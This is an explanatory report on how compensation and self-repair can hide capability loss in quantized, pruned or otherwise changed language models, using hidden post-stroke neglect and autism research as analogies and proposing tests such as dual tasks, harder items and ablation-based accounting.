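# How compensation can hide damage from model evaluations, and how to test for it

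## What compensation is, and why a good score may not show it

In psychology and neurology, compensation means keeping up a performance by other means after damage to the process that normally produced it. A person who has lost part of an ability may still pass a test of it by working harder or by solving the test another way. Similarly, a language model altered after training can still give correct answers even though part of the process behind them no longer works as it did. An evaluator typically has two nearly identical scores, one from before the change and one from after, and must decide whether the model lost anything.

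Four kinds of change to a model come up most often. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually to teach it a skill or a style of answering. Quantization stores the model's weights (the numbers set by training) with fewer bits each, so the model fits on cheaper hardware. Models are usually released with sixteen bits per weight; INT4 uses four and INT3 uses three. Pruning removes weights or whole components, such as layers, from a trained model. Unlearning removes chosen knowledge from a trained model without retraining it from the start. In this report, the reference model is the model before any of these changes, and the changed model is the model after. Comparing them is fair only if both are tested under the same conditions.

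Many people run a changed model without thinking of it as changed. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) counted over 200,000 builds on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in GGUF, a file format for quantized models. They also note that Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, downloads a 4-bit version of several well-known models by default. They know of no standard model card (the document in which a developer reports test results) that lists the quantized version's scores beside the original's.

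When someone does run the comparison, the result often looks reassuring. In *ACE-Compression* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B scored 88.2% on a Chinese exam benchmark at 16 bits, and between 87.0% and 87.7% after quantization by three methods. That drop of 0.5 to 1.2 points could be noise, a trivial loss, or the part of a larger loss that the benchmark detects.

The score can't show which, because a benchmark measures a phenomenon only indirectly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a scoring rule that together stand in for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the rule is an exact match with the right number. How far the score supports claims about the phenomenon is its construct validity. Of the 445 benchmark articles reviewed in the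 paper, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers nevertheless mostly report scores as if they were the same thing as capabilities. A score gives only the share of the benchmark's items on which the model's output matched the answer key under the test conditions. It doesn't show how the model produced those outputs or what resources it used.

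This has already happened at Anthropic. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in April 2026 the company added an instruction to its programming assistant's prompt to keep answers short, after several weeks of testing had found no regressions. Users complained, and one evaluation in a broader set then showed a 3% drop. Although this changed the prompt rather than the model's weights, the problem was the same, because the original tests did not measure what had got worse.

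### Deficit, compensation and output harm

The most useful definition comes from developmental psychology. *Conceptualising compensation in neurodevelopmental disorders* (Livingston and Happé, 2017) starts with adults with dyslexia who now read normally. Their trouble with processing speech sounds might have gone away, it might only have been a delay, or they might be reading in a different way. The evidence favours the last explanation. Sensitive tasks such as rapid picture naming still reveal the old difficulty, and these adults read more slowly than others under time pressure or in loud background noise.

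Livingston and Happé therefore define compensation as the processes that improve a condition's outward presentation "despite persisting core deficit(s)" in cognition or the brain. A compensated person behaves better than their underlying cognition would predict. Two people can therefore behave alike with very different deficits, so good behaviour is not evidence of a mild deficit. No purely behavioural test can measure compensation, because compensation is a gap between behaviour and the cognition underlying it. The definition is for conditions present from early development. Damage to a finished model is closer to acquired brain damage, such as a stroke that leaves a patient neglecting one side of space, and Livingston and Happé doubt that a definition made for one group must fit the other. But the idea of a gap between behaviour and what underlies it applies well enough to models, and researchers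 can measure that gap in a model.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, did so with a very simple task. Mary and John go to a store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model must supply "Mary". A model gives every candidate next word a raw score, its logit, and the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John" is the answer's margin. Certain attention heads, components that carry information from one place in the text to another, find the right name and add to this margin. Let $D$ be the fall in what those heads contribute directly, and $H$ the fall in the margin itself. Then

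$$\text{repair} = D - H .$$

Gupta and colleagues quantized ten of these heads to four bits in Pythia-410M, a small research model. The heads' contribution to the margin fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin itself fell by only 0.54. The rest of the network made up the other 1.16 logits, about two thirds of the damage, through a response known as self-repair. They calibrated the quantization badly on purpose, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and don't predict what a good quantizer would do.

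A *deficit* is a loss in the part or process that normally performs a task, whether or not the loss shows in the output. *Output harm* is the part of the deficit that affects the answer or the score. *Compensation* occurs when other parts, strategies or extra effort keep performance up although the deficit remains. A *masked loss* is any deficit that the test in use does not detect. Compensation is only one possible reason for a masked loss, so we can't infer it from a steady score.

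### Six reasons a score can hold

The removed part may have been redundant. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed single layers from three models of seven to eight billion parameters and found that removing a few of them, including early layers in Qwen and some deeper ones in Llama, did almost no harm. When a part is redundant, removing it leaves no deficit to hide, so the model performs as well as before even on harder tests, its other components contribute what they did before, and its answers take no more work. One test can't establish redundancy, because a layer that one task doesn't need may be essential to another. In the same experiments, removals that sharply hurt mathematics and code left summarization largely stable.

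Alternatively, the deficit is real and the model compensates for it. In the Pythia repair, other parts of the model compensate. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that quantized reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can keep their accuracy while the working gets longer. Compensation by effort would look more like this. The first kind can be observed in the contributions of other components, and the second in the number of reasoning tokens (the pieces of text a model writes while working towards its answer). Longer working is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the added text in that study repeated earlier steps without making the answers more correct. Recovery from errors can also hide problems. In September 2025 Anthropic explained why its evaluations had missed a decline that users noticed. One reason, in a passage quoted by the programmer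 Simon Willison (2025), was that "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". The decline was caused by faulty serving infrastructure, not a change to the model.

A model can also pass a test that doesn't require the damaged ability. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) pruned layers from two 8-billion-parameter models and gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. When they took the option the model rated most likely as its answer, only the loss of the earliest layers did much harm. When the model had to write out its answer, losing middle and deep layers caused large drops. Shrestha and colleagues saw a similar split after removing a quarter of Llama's layers and retraining it. The model kept nearly 90% of its performance on classification tests but 63.4% on tests that required it to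 generate a solution. Song's comparison is cleaner because it uses the same exam for both formats, whereas Shrestha's uses different tests, and generative tests are often harder to begin with.

Singh and colleagues asked a one-billion-parameter model, quantized to roughly 2.6 bits per weight, to use "dirge" in sentences. It used the word every time, once in "We decided to take a dirge through Europe". When asked what the word means, it answered that "dirge" was not a recognized English word, though the unquantized model had defined it correctly. An evaluator can distinguish this kind of success from compensation by asking for the same knowledge in a form that needs the ability. A compensating model should still get it right, perhaps more slowly, while a model that was passing by another route fails.

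Support from outside the model can also compensate for damage. Song and colleagues found that pruning reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy less when the prompt included retrieved evidence than when the model had to answer unaided. Livingston and Happé call such support in humans environmental scaffolding. For example, Italian spelling follows sound so regularly that few children are slow to learn to read, though specific tasks still identify those with dyslexia. Retries are an easily overlooked form of support. Suppose a model gets five independent attempts at a coding task, and an automatic check accepts any that works. If its success rate per attempt falls from 80% to 60%, its success rate per task falls only from 99.97% to 98.98%. Switching off retrieval and tools, or counting attempts, exposes the hidden loss.

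A good score can also hide damage through dilution, when the loss is confined to so few test items that it hardly moves the average. Under the same heavy quantization, every model below two billion parameters that Singh and colleagues tested gave 20 to 67% fewer correct definitions of rare words than before. In all eight small models compared, the loss was larger for rare words than for common ones. A general exam contains few rare words. If 20 questions in 1,000 depend on them and the model now gets half of those wrong, the score drops by one percentage point, about what Qwen2.5-32B lost on its exam. *ACE-Compression* reports that broad exam accuracy holds up better than many finer-grained measures, which is consistent with dilution but doesn't prove it. To test for dilution, evaluators can break the score down by type of item and see whether the loss is concentrated in one type.

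Last, the test may be too easy. All six Pythia models that Gupta and colleagues used picked the right name on 99 to 100% of the prompts before damage, with an average margin of roughly four to five logits. Damage can remove most of that margin without changing accuracy, as long as "Mary" still scores higher than "John". This is a ceiling effect, which harder items or a graded measure such as the margin will reveal. Bean and colleagues note that models now reach the ceiling on standard benchmarks quickly.

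More than one of these can affect a single result. In the Pythia experiment, compensation absorbed two thirds of the deficit, and the ceiling would probably have hidden most of the remaining third from anyone looking only at accuracy.

Evaluators can also make the reverse error of treating an ability as lost when it is only held back. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities, which the right prompt or a small change to the model's internal state can bring out, from absent ones, which the model could gain only by training. Sometimes the obstacle is just formatting. After losing certain layers, Mistral began to garble the markers around code blocks, and Shrestha and colleagues warn that this alone can disrupt automatic scoring, regardless of the code's quality. The error matters most in unlearning, where knowledge that someone wanted removed can look gone when it is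 only held back.

### If the answers are right, was there a loss?

An engineer could fairly object that none of this matters, because a capability is what a system can do. If the changed model gives the right answers, it has the capability, and only specialists need to care which attention heads produce them. *The Master Key Hypothesis* similarly defines a capability as measurable behaviour that stays significantly above a baseline, with no mention of mechanism. There is some support for this view in the clinical literature too. Livingston and Happé contrast a blind person's white stick, which helps with obstacles and little else, with echolocation, which builds a rich picture of nearby space by an unusual route. It would be odd to deny that the echolocator has a sense of space.

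But the behavioural definition also requires the behaviour to survive small changes in the question and the prompt, so one good score isn't enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) distinguishes global abilities, which can be exercised across a wide range of circumstances, from local ones, which work only in a narrow range. A tennis player who can serve only without wind or distractions has a local ability. The entry also distinguishes narrow abilities, which depend only on the agent's own constitution, from wide ones, which depend on its surroundings as well. It reserves "ability" for agents, but the distinctions don't depend on that restriction and can be applied to models. Two models can both "have" an ability even if one has it only locally, or only with a search engine attached.

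So the objection holds for a model that will only be used under the conditions of its test, with the same tools and budget. Few models are used that way, and we can measure the differences in the rest.

A standard test can miss damage that appears under other conditions. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that image classifiers with 4-bit weights lost less than one percentage point on the standard ImageNet test, but one of them lost 5.62 points on images with badly distorted contrast and over 4 on sketches. The classifiers worked well under a narrower range of conditions than before, though it is unknown whether anything in them was compensating.

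Longer reasoning makes each answer slower and more expensive, which reduces the savings that quantization was meant to bring, but how much longer the reasoning gets is disputed. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) looked only at questions that both the reference model and the quantized one answered correctly on all three runs. It found that the quantized model used just 2 to 3% more thinking tokens, while token counts varied by about 19% between runs of the same question. The effect is real, but detecting one that small takes many paired comparisons, and it would rarely be a reason on its own to reject a model.

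The third difference is reserve, the capacity a model has left to compensate for further damage. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, some heads normally lower the right answer's margin slightly. When the heads that feed them fail, they lower it less, which restores part of the loss. Gupta and colleagues put the total reduction at 0.41 logits. Switching off ten retrieval heads removed 0.32 of that, so this source could offset at most another 0.09 logits. Other components continue to help, but a model in this state has already used some reserve that the reference model still has. Adding the same further damage or load to both models and seeing which fails first would show how much it has used.

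## Patients who pass the standard tests

Stroke researchers have tested people by adding load in this way. Most of their work concerns spatial neglect, a failure to notice or respond to things on one side of space that blindness or paralysis can't explain. Each half of the brain deals mainly with the opposite side of the world, so damage to the right hemisphere typically leads to neglect of the left side. In the first days after a stroke, neglect is often obvious because the patient's head and eyes turn to the right. Bonato (2012), in *Neglect and Extinction Depend Greatly on Task Demands*, cites recovery rates of 60 to 90% within three to twelve months, but suspects that some of the patients counted as recovered still have neglect that the tests don't detect.

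Clinicians usually test for neglect with paper and pencil. In a cancellation test, the patient gets a sheet covered in small figures and crosses out every figure of one kind, such as small stars. In line bisection, the patient marks the middle of a line. Someone with severe neglect leaves figures on the left of the sheet untouched and marks the line too far to the right. The cancellation score is normally just the number of figures the patient found or missed, and the test often has no time limit.

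Unlimited time matters because neglect harms automatic shifts of attention more than deliberate ones. Patients' attention still goes to the right first, but those who have learned to look left can do so on purpose. The stars stay in place until the patient gets to them, so the finished sheet looks like anyone else's. Bonato's review describes an experiment by Bartolomeo that seems to show patients doing this. People who had apparently recovered from neglect responded more slowly to things on their left at the start of a computer test but were within the normal range by the end, apparently because they gave the task extra attention once they knew what it required.

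### Taking the time away

A computer can flash a target so briefly that the patient has no chance to look again. In 1988 Anton and colleagues gave patients with right-hemisphere damage three standard paper tests and a task in which lights came on, singly or in pairs, along a wide semicircle. Bonato reports that the light task identified neglect in 54% of the patients, occupational therapy scores in 28%, and the paper tests in 20%. The higher figure doesn't prove that the light task was accurate, since a test that many healthy people fail would also give a high figure. Giannakou, Lin and Punt write in *Computer-based assessment of unilateral spatial neglect* (2022) that there is no agreed standard to settle such disputes.

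In a more informative experiment from 2010, Bonato and four colleagues tested four patients one to two months after a right-hemisphere stroke. Only one of the patients had neglect on the paper tests. On each trial a dot flashed on the left, on the right or on both sides, while a letter appeared in the centre of the screen and a voice spoke a number. The researchers set the flash length for each patient beforehand, between 50 and 650 milliseconds, so that the task was neither trivial nor impossible.

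The patients did this under three sets of instructions. In the single task they only reported where the dots were. In the visual dual task they also named the letter, and in the auditory dual task they counted up in twos from the spoken number before reporting the dots. They saw and heard the same things in all three tasks.

On two-sided trials, the patients missed the left dot 18.4% of the time in the single task, 90% when they also had to name the letter, and 84% when they also had to count. (Missing one of a pair is called extinction, and researchers disagree about whether it is mild neglect or a separate problem.) Two patients with normal paper tests also missed 30% and 80% of the left dots that appeared alone, but only when they had a second task. Healthy people made almost no errors in any condition. Counting raised the patients' miss rate nearly as much as naming the letter did, even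 though counting doesn't compete for vision. This suggests that the patients had been using some general supply of attention to keep track of the left side.

In *Computer-Based Attention-Demanding Testing Unveils Severe Neglect in Apparently Intact Patients*, Bonato, Priftis and colleagues (2013) repeated the comparison with ten patients who showed no neglect on cancellation tests. The patients missed about 40% of left targets in the single task and about 70% with a second task. According to Bonato's review, the same patients had missed 7% of left targets and 5.5% of right targets on the cancellation tests, which is no real difference.

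### The case of GB

One patient, GB, shows how long a deficit can stay hidden. She had a stroke at 63 that affected most of the area supplied by the right middle cerebral artery. A month later she scored in the normal range on the Behavioural Inattention Test, a set of paper tests that many clinicians treat as the standard for neglect. But she missed over 80% of the targets on her left when she had a second task to do.

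At home GB kept bumping into things on her left. Such collisions are usually hard to interpret after a stroke, because a weak arm or leg can cause them too, but she had no weakness. Her paper tests also had some odd features that didn't count toward her scores. She crossed out targets accurately and fairly quickly, but always started in the right half of the page. On a test of joining items in order, she performed normally on the simple version but was very slow when she had to switch between two sequences.

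She then improved, and by about a year after the stroke she was passing the dual tasks as well. Bonato (2015), in *Unveiling residual, spontaneous recovery from subtle hemispatial neglect three years after stroke*, reports that she missed only 1.5% of left targets on average in three sessions between months 11 and 29. In the last of those sessions, Bonato shrank the dot from 8 millimetres to 3 and ran the same tasks again.

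| Small dots missed on the left | Position only | With counting | With a letter to name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 29 | 21.4% | 53.1% | 78.1% |
| Month 40 | 0% | 16.1% | 32.3% |
| Month 41 | 0% | 3.1% | 37.5% |

At month 29, GB missed no more than 6.3% of the small dots on her right in any condition. A healthy woman of the same age missed none of the small dots on her left. At month 41, GB repeated the task with the large dots and again made no errors.

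Bonato concludes that neither the small dot nor the second task was enough by itself. That is true of the last two sessions, but at month 29 the small dot alone made her miss about a fifth of the targets on the left and only 3.1% on the right. He makes a better case that her later improvement was real recovery. She had done more than 3,500 trials by the end, so practice might have explained the improvement. But she did no worse when he moved the left dot to new heights on the screen, and her performance tended to decline within each session. She was not guessing either, because she never reported a dot in trials that had none.

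GB still had the deficit when she passed the paper tests at one month and a much harder test at one year. A pass on a hard test, like a pass on an easy one, may show only that the patient has enough capacity left for that test. Anyone will fail a test that is made hard enough, so the healthy woman's perfect score is important evidence that this test was not too hard for a healthy person.

### Traces in a normal performance

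Even when the score is normal, the way a patient reaches it may not be. Bonato's review and later studies describe several indirect signs of a hidden deficit:

- Slowness. Villarreal, Linnavuo and colleagues (2022), in *Computer-Based Assessment*, gave a difficult star-cancellation sheet to 20 people who had had a right-hemisphere stroke. They missed 1 to 2% of the targets, about as many as healthy people, but took 135 seconds on average where healthy people took 95.
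- The starting point. Like GB, many patients with mild neglect begin their search on the right.
- Corrected movements. About five months after a stroke, some patients reached for objects as accurately as healthy people. Recordings of the movement showed that the hand first veered to the right and came back only near the end.
- Variability. Patients with neglect work through a cancellation sheet at a less even speed and in a less orderly way.
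- The cost of a second task, meaning how much worse the patient does when something else needs attention as well.

Slowness is the easiest of these signs to measure but the weakest evidence, because damage to the right hemisphere slows people down even in tasks that have nothing to do with space. A hand that veers to the right, or a search that starts there, is better evidence because the error is in the direction expected from neglect. But the absence of a sign proves little. When Villarreal and colleagues recorded which star each person selected first on a large screen, the stroke patients didn't differ reliably from healthy people, although a dual task revealed a deficit in the same group.

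Some of these deficits have serious consequences. Bonato's review mentions a man who, twelve years after his stroke, responded more slowly to targets on his left in a demanding computer test. He had crashed his car several times, each time on the left side.

### Why left and right make a good comparison

However, a test that adds a second task might measure general difficulty with the task rather than neglect. A second task is hard for anyone, and harder for stroke patients, who tire, lose track of the instructions and respond slowly.

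But tiredness or confusion should cause errors on both sides. In the 2013 study, the patients missed about 70% of left targets under dual tasks and, according to Bonato's review, only 4.5% of right ones. The right side serves as a control within the same patient, so age, medication and sleep are the same for both sides. According to the review, this also makes the test more sensitive, since the examiner doesn't have to allow for how much healthy people differ from one another. Healthy controls are still used to check whether the task itself favours one side.

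Blini, Romeo and colleagues added a stricter control in *Multi-tasking uncovers right spatial neglect and extinction in chronic left-hemisphere stroke patients*. They tested ten people with left-hemisphere damage, in whom any neglect should be on the right. All ten passed the paper tests, but under load most missed many targets on the right. They also gave the same tasks to ten healthy older people and eight people with mild cognitive impairment, a general decline in thinking less severe than dementia. Neither group showed a bias to one side. Reduced mental capacity alone therefore doesn't produce the pattern, although only eight people with cognitive impairment were tested.

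According to Bonato's review, Peers and colleagues found instead that harder tasks shift attention to the right whichever hemisphere is damaged. If so, the load itself could cause some of the left-side misses in right-hemisphere patients. But a general shift to the right can't explain why Blini's patients missed targets on the right. *Attentional load impacts multisensory integration, without leading to spatial processing asymmetries* states that when healthy people do show such biases under load, the effects are much smaller than in patients, whose biases it describes as sometimes dramatic. The shift that Peers found might add a little to the misses on the left, but it can't account for most of them.

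The patient's good side can also be impaired. *Ipsilesional Impairments of Visual Awareness After Right-Hemispheric Stroke* tested patients with severe neglect of the left by flashing targets only on their right. When they had to report two targets and do a second task, they did particularly badly with the target farthest to the right. If both sides get worse under load, the difference between them understates what the patient has lost. This makes the comparison a conservative test for a deficit, because the error doesn't make a healthy person look impaired.

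### What happens in larger groups

With samples of four patients, ten patients and one woman, these studies are weak evidence for claims about stroke patients in general. They also aren't independent, since Bonato is an author of most of them. Two later studies included more patients.

In Helsinki, Villarreal and colleagues tested 20 people with right-hemisphere strokes, 20 with left-hemisphere strokes and 20 healthy volunteers. The strokes had happened about three and a half months earlier. Clinicians had originally diagnosed neglect in 55% of the right-hemisphere group, but by the time of the study none showed it on a standard cancellation test. To see whether a bigger test would detect what a small one missed, the researchers projected a cancellation test on a screen almost three metres wide. The right-hemisphere patients missed 1% of targets on the left, the same as the healthy group.

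The dual task did reveal a deficit. While naming a letter, the right-hemisphere patients missed 18% of single dots on the left, compared with 2% for the healthy group. When dots appeared on both sides, the patients missed the left one 12% of the time, compared with 1% for the healthy group.

This supports the earlier work, but the effect is far smaller than the 70 to 90% in the case series, and the evidence for a difference between left and right is weaker. The same patients also missed 12% of single dots on the right, so part of the 18% could be general difficulty with a demanding task. The difference between sides was statistically significant only in the auditory task with dots on both sides, where they missed 7% on the left and 1% on the right. The left-hemisphere group as a whole showed no bias in the dual tasks, unlike most of Blini's patients.

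Differences between the patients probably explain much of the gap. The Helsinki team excluded people with severe cognitive or motor symptoms, and all the participants were receiving neuropsychological rehabilitation. An average over 20 people can also hide a few who miss a lot. Hidden neglect after a stroke is real, but the dramatic percentages come from small groups and shouldn't be taken as typical.

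The largest sample, 102 patients with right-hemisphere damage, is in Vasyura, Kovyazina and colleagues (2025), *Validation of the Keen Eye computer-based method for diagnosing visual neglect*. Errors on a dual task separated the 38 patients with neglect from the 64 without it very well. However, clinicians had assigned patients to these groups by examining them. They looked at everyday behaviour and at details such as where patients began a drawing, so they probably caught more than a cancellation score would. Still, agreement with their diagnosis can't show that the new test detects neglect that clinicians miss.

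Researchers can also make a test harder without adding a second task. *Increased scene complexity during free visual exploration reveals residual unilateral neglect* found leftover neglect in recovered patients by having them look freely at more complex scenes. Giannakou and colleagues note that stroke services have not yet adopted computer-based tests, despite extensive research showing that these can be more sensitive.

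### Blocking one particular route

A second task uses up attention in general, so it shows that a patient was compensating but not how. In *Prefrontal Cortex Lesions Impair Object-Spatial Integration*, Voytek, Soltani and colleagues (2012) tried to block one specific means of compensation. Their ten patients had damage on only one side of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The researchers suspected that the intact side was helping, which would require the visual information to reach it. That information crosses between the hemispheres within a fraction of a second.

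The patients saw an unfamiliar object and a grey square for 200 milliseconds on one side of the screen. After a delay they saw a second object and had to judge whether it was the same object, now in the place where the square had been. On some trials a patch of visual noise appeared on the opposite side, where the other hemisphere would process it. Noise shown at the same time as the object should have disturbed the information as it crossed between the hemispheres. Noise shown half a second later should have come after the information had crossed, so it controlled for simple distraction.

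With the early noise, patients took 969 milliseconds to recognise a match they had first seen on the side served by the damaged hemisphere, and 904 milliseconds when they had first seen it on the other side. Nine of the ten patients showed this delay, and it was longer in those with more damage. With the late noise, the difference was 36 milliseconds and not significant.

The design is clever, but the result is modest. The 65-millisecond delay appeared only in response times and only on matching trials, and the comparison with healthy people was right at the usual threshold for significance. The patients were also about 200 milliseconds slower than healthy people on both sides, even without noise. The researchers acknowledge that this general slowness could have many causes. Only the extra delay on one side, when the noise came at the right moment, suggests that the intact hemisphere was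 helping.

### When there is no good side

Most deficits don't affect one half of space and spare the other, so researchers need another comparison. Dyslexia is a fairly easy case because the underlying problem, processing speech sounds, can be tested separately from reading. Livingston and Happé describe how adults with dyslexia who now read well get around this problem. Some match an unfamiliar word to a familiar one with a similar spelling, and others rely on visual images or the meaning of the sentence. Brain scans fit this account. These adults generally show less activity than usual in left-hemisphere areas that process speech sounds, and more in other areas, including part of the right frontal lobe.

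They also suggest how to tell compensation from real recovery, using autism as their example. If a person's difficulty has gone, a second task that takes up attention should hurt their performance no more than anyone else's. Someone with what they call shallow compensation does well in a structured assessment but struggles in fast, ambiguous situations. Deep compensation is harder to detect because the person also passes tests of the underlying ability, though perhaps more slowly. They published these claims in 2017 as predictions, not findings.

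A year later, Livingston, Colvert and colleagues (2018), in *Good social skills despite poor theory of mind*, measured the gap between behaviour and cognition in 136 autistic adolescents. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people think and feel. To test it, the researchers showed the adolescents short animations in which one triangle tries to influence another's state of mind, and scored their descriptions from 0 to 8. They measured social behaviour with a standard observation in which a higher score means more difficulty.

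They then divided the adolescents by their scores on both measures. Forty-two, whom they called high compensators, had poor theory of mind but good social scores. Their average social score was 4.4, about the same as the 4.9 of adolescents who did well on both measures. Another 40, the low compensators, had similarly poor theory of mind but a worse average social score of 12.1. An observer who saw only the behaviour would have grouped the high compensators with the adolescents who did well on both measures.

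The high compensators had an average IQ of 95, and the low compensators 86. The high compensators also did better on tests of executive function (planning, switching between rules and holding back a response). They reported more anxiety, though the overall difference was borderline and their parents didn't report it. Among adolescents with good theory of mind, those with good social scores didn't differ in these ways from those with poor scores. That makes it less likely that high IQ goes with better social behaviour in everyone.

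Even so, this is weaker evidence than GB's. Each adolescent did one theory-of-mind task with four animations, and the researchers split the group at the middle score. Some of the supposed compensators may just have done badly on that one task. Because the study compared different people at one time, it can't show that intelligence made the compensation possible or that compensating made anyone anxious.

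In Livingston, Shah and Happé (2019), *Compensatory strategies below the behavioural surface in autism*, 136 adults with and without an autism diagnosis described preparing small talk in advance and working out rules for eye contact. They found this tiring, and harder when they were stressed or distracted. Fast conversation was often too much for them. Dual tasks affect stroke patients in a similar way, but the evidence here is self-report. *Quantifying compensatory strategies in adults with and without diagnosed autism* (Livingston, Shah and colleagues, 2020) scored the answers of 117 of the same people by counting the strategies each person mentioned. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better compensation, because people can report strategies that fail. The advert had asked for people who use strategies in social situations, and neither study observed them socially or tested their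 theory of mind, so their accounts couldn't be checked.

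## How the rest of a network makes up for a damaged part

Researchers can measure what each part of a language model adds to an answer, switch off one part, and see which others change. The autistic adults could describe their strategies, but they could not show anyone what their brains were doing.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model keeps a running sum, a long list of numbers to which every layer adds its results. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens, while the other main components, MLP layers, work on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model rescales the sum to a standard size and converts it into the logits of the possible next tokens.

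Apart from the rescaling, a logit is a sum of contributions. If an attention head contributes 0.5 logits to the right answer, switching it off, which researchers call ablation, should lower that answer's logit by 0.5, provided nothing else changes. In practice, the logit often falls by much less.

### Heads that take over

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) first described this in detail in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They traced how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Three heads in the later layers, which they called name movers, find the right name and raise its logit. On average, the right name's logit was 3.56 higher than the wrong name's. When they ablated all the name movers at once, they were surprised that this margin shrank by only 5%.

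Other heads had taken over. Of the eight that now contributed most, four had already behaved much like name movers. The rest had been doing other things, such as copying both names equally. Wang and colleagues suspected that this backup came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one part.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) ruled out dropout as the general explanation by finding compensation in a seven-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. The researchers gave the model 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole layers of attention heads. In one example, after they removed attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where the rest of the network restored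 about 70% of the lost logit.

A network's ability to compensate is surprising because nobody ablates a model's layers during normal use, so the ability seems to waste parameters. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself might sometimes break a component, which would favor networks that can compensate.

Both studies used narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, instead ablated single attention heads while running several models on up to a million tokens of ordinary training text. They measured self-repair as the expected drop in the correct token's logit minus the actual drop.

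Researchers found self-repair in many of the later heads of every model family they tested, but it was rarely complete. It also varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the network repaired almost nothing, and sometimes the right token had a higher logit than before the ablation. An average repair rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will get a particular answer right.

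Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to the final rescaling, which has nothing to do with the task. Removing a component usually makes the running sum smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number and everything that remains gets larger. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, and one head supplies 0.5 of it. Ablating the head leaves 9.5. If the remaining contributions then grow by 2%, the logit ends up at 9.69, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5 even though no other component has responded.

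### Suppression that eases off

Some repair comes from components that normally work against the answer. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one such attention head in GPT-2 small. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head picks up this prediction and attends to the word's earlier appearance.
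3. It lowers that word's logit.

Suppressing copied words helps with a prompt like "All's fair in love and", where plain copying would repeat "love" but the right word is "war". When the task is to repeat a name, though, a head that does this lowers the logit of the right answer. Ablating the name movers reduces copying, so the head has less to suppress and the right name's logit partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues found that two heads of this kind account for 39% of the self-repair in this task. The backup heads instead attend more to a name once the name movers stop copying it.

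Calling the weaker suppression a repair can be misleading. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which one component adds to a logit and a later one removes 70% of what the first added. If the first adds 1, the two together raise the logit by only 0.3. Ablating the first component can also stop the suppression, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the 0.7 difference is counted as repair. But no component has done anything new, and the ablated component never raised the final logit by a full 1.

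*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes this objection, arguing that the opposing connection between such components already exists in the undamaged model, and that researchers have mostly looked for compensators only after deleting something. This is a good reason to distrust the word "repair", but it matters less to an evaluator, because the damaged component's work is still missing while the score has hardly changed.

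### Accounting for the whole response

Gupta and colleagues separate these effects with an equation. They damage the heads that find "Mary", which they call retrieval heads. As before, $D$ is the deficit in those heads' direct contribution to the margin between "Mary" and "John", and $H$ is the output harm. The repair, $D - H$, now has three parts, each in logits and averaged over many prompts:

- $R$, the release, is the reduction in what the copy-suppression heads take away.
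- $B$, the backup response, is the net change in what all the other heads and MLP layers contribute.
- $N$ is the part of the change that these contributions leave out, which comes from the final rescaling.

$$H = D - R - B - N$$

The equation always balances because $N$ is defined as the remainder after the other terms. It therefore can't confirm or refute any theory of repair, but it does show where the repair came from.

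When Gupta and colleagues ablated the ten retrieval heads that contribute most in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, the network repaired 0.97 logits of the deficit. Released suppression supplied 0.32 of that and the backup response 0.51, which leaves 0.14 for the rescaling. As they ablated more heads, backup became more important, and from twenty heads onward it supplied at least twice as much as release. With the largest numbers of ablated heads, simple subtraction predicted that the model would prefer "John" on average, but the model still preferred "Mary".

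In the Pythia-410M experiment with ten quantized heads, the deficit was 1.70 logits and the harm was 0.54, so $R + B + N$, the difference between them, was 1.16. The quantized heads still worked, but less well, so the response doesn't depend on removing a component completely. This matters when applying these results to compressed models.

Release and backup are not as separate as the notation implies. $B$ is a net figure, so one head's increase can cancel another's decrease. It also includes MLP layers, and Rushing and Nanda found individual MLP neurons that suppress a prediction but suppress it less after an ablation. Some of what Gupta and colleagues count as backup may therefore be release from another source.

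### Stopping the other heads from responding

So far this shows only that other components changed and the margin held up. To test whether the changes protected the answer, Gupta and colleagues damaged the retrieval heads as before, but forced selected other heads to give exactly the output they had given in the undamaged model. They chose the heads and the amount of damage on one set of prompts and ran the test on 2,000 new ones. As a control, they forced the outputs of heads that hardly respond to the damage in the same way.

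| Pythia model | 410M | 1B | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.756 | 0.888 | 0.829 | 0.851 |
| Harm, heads free to respond | −0.067 | −0.226 | −0.027 | 0.476 | 0.561 | 0.581 |
| Harm, backup heads fixed | 0.078 | −0.125 | 0.354 | 1.316 | 0.675 | 0.878 |
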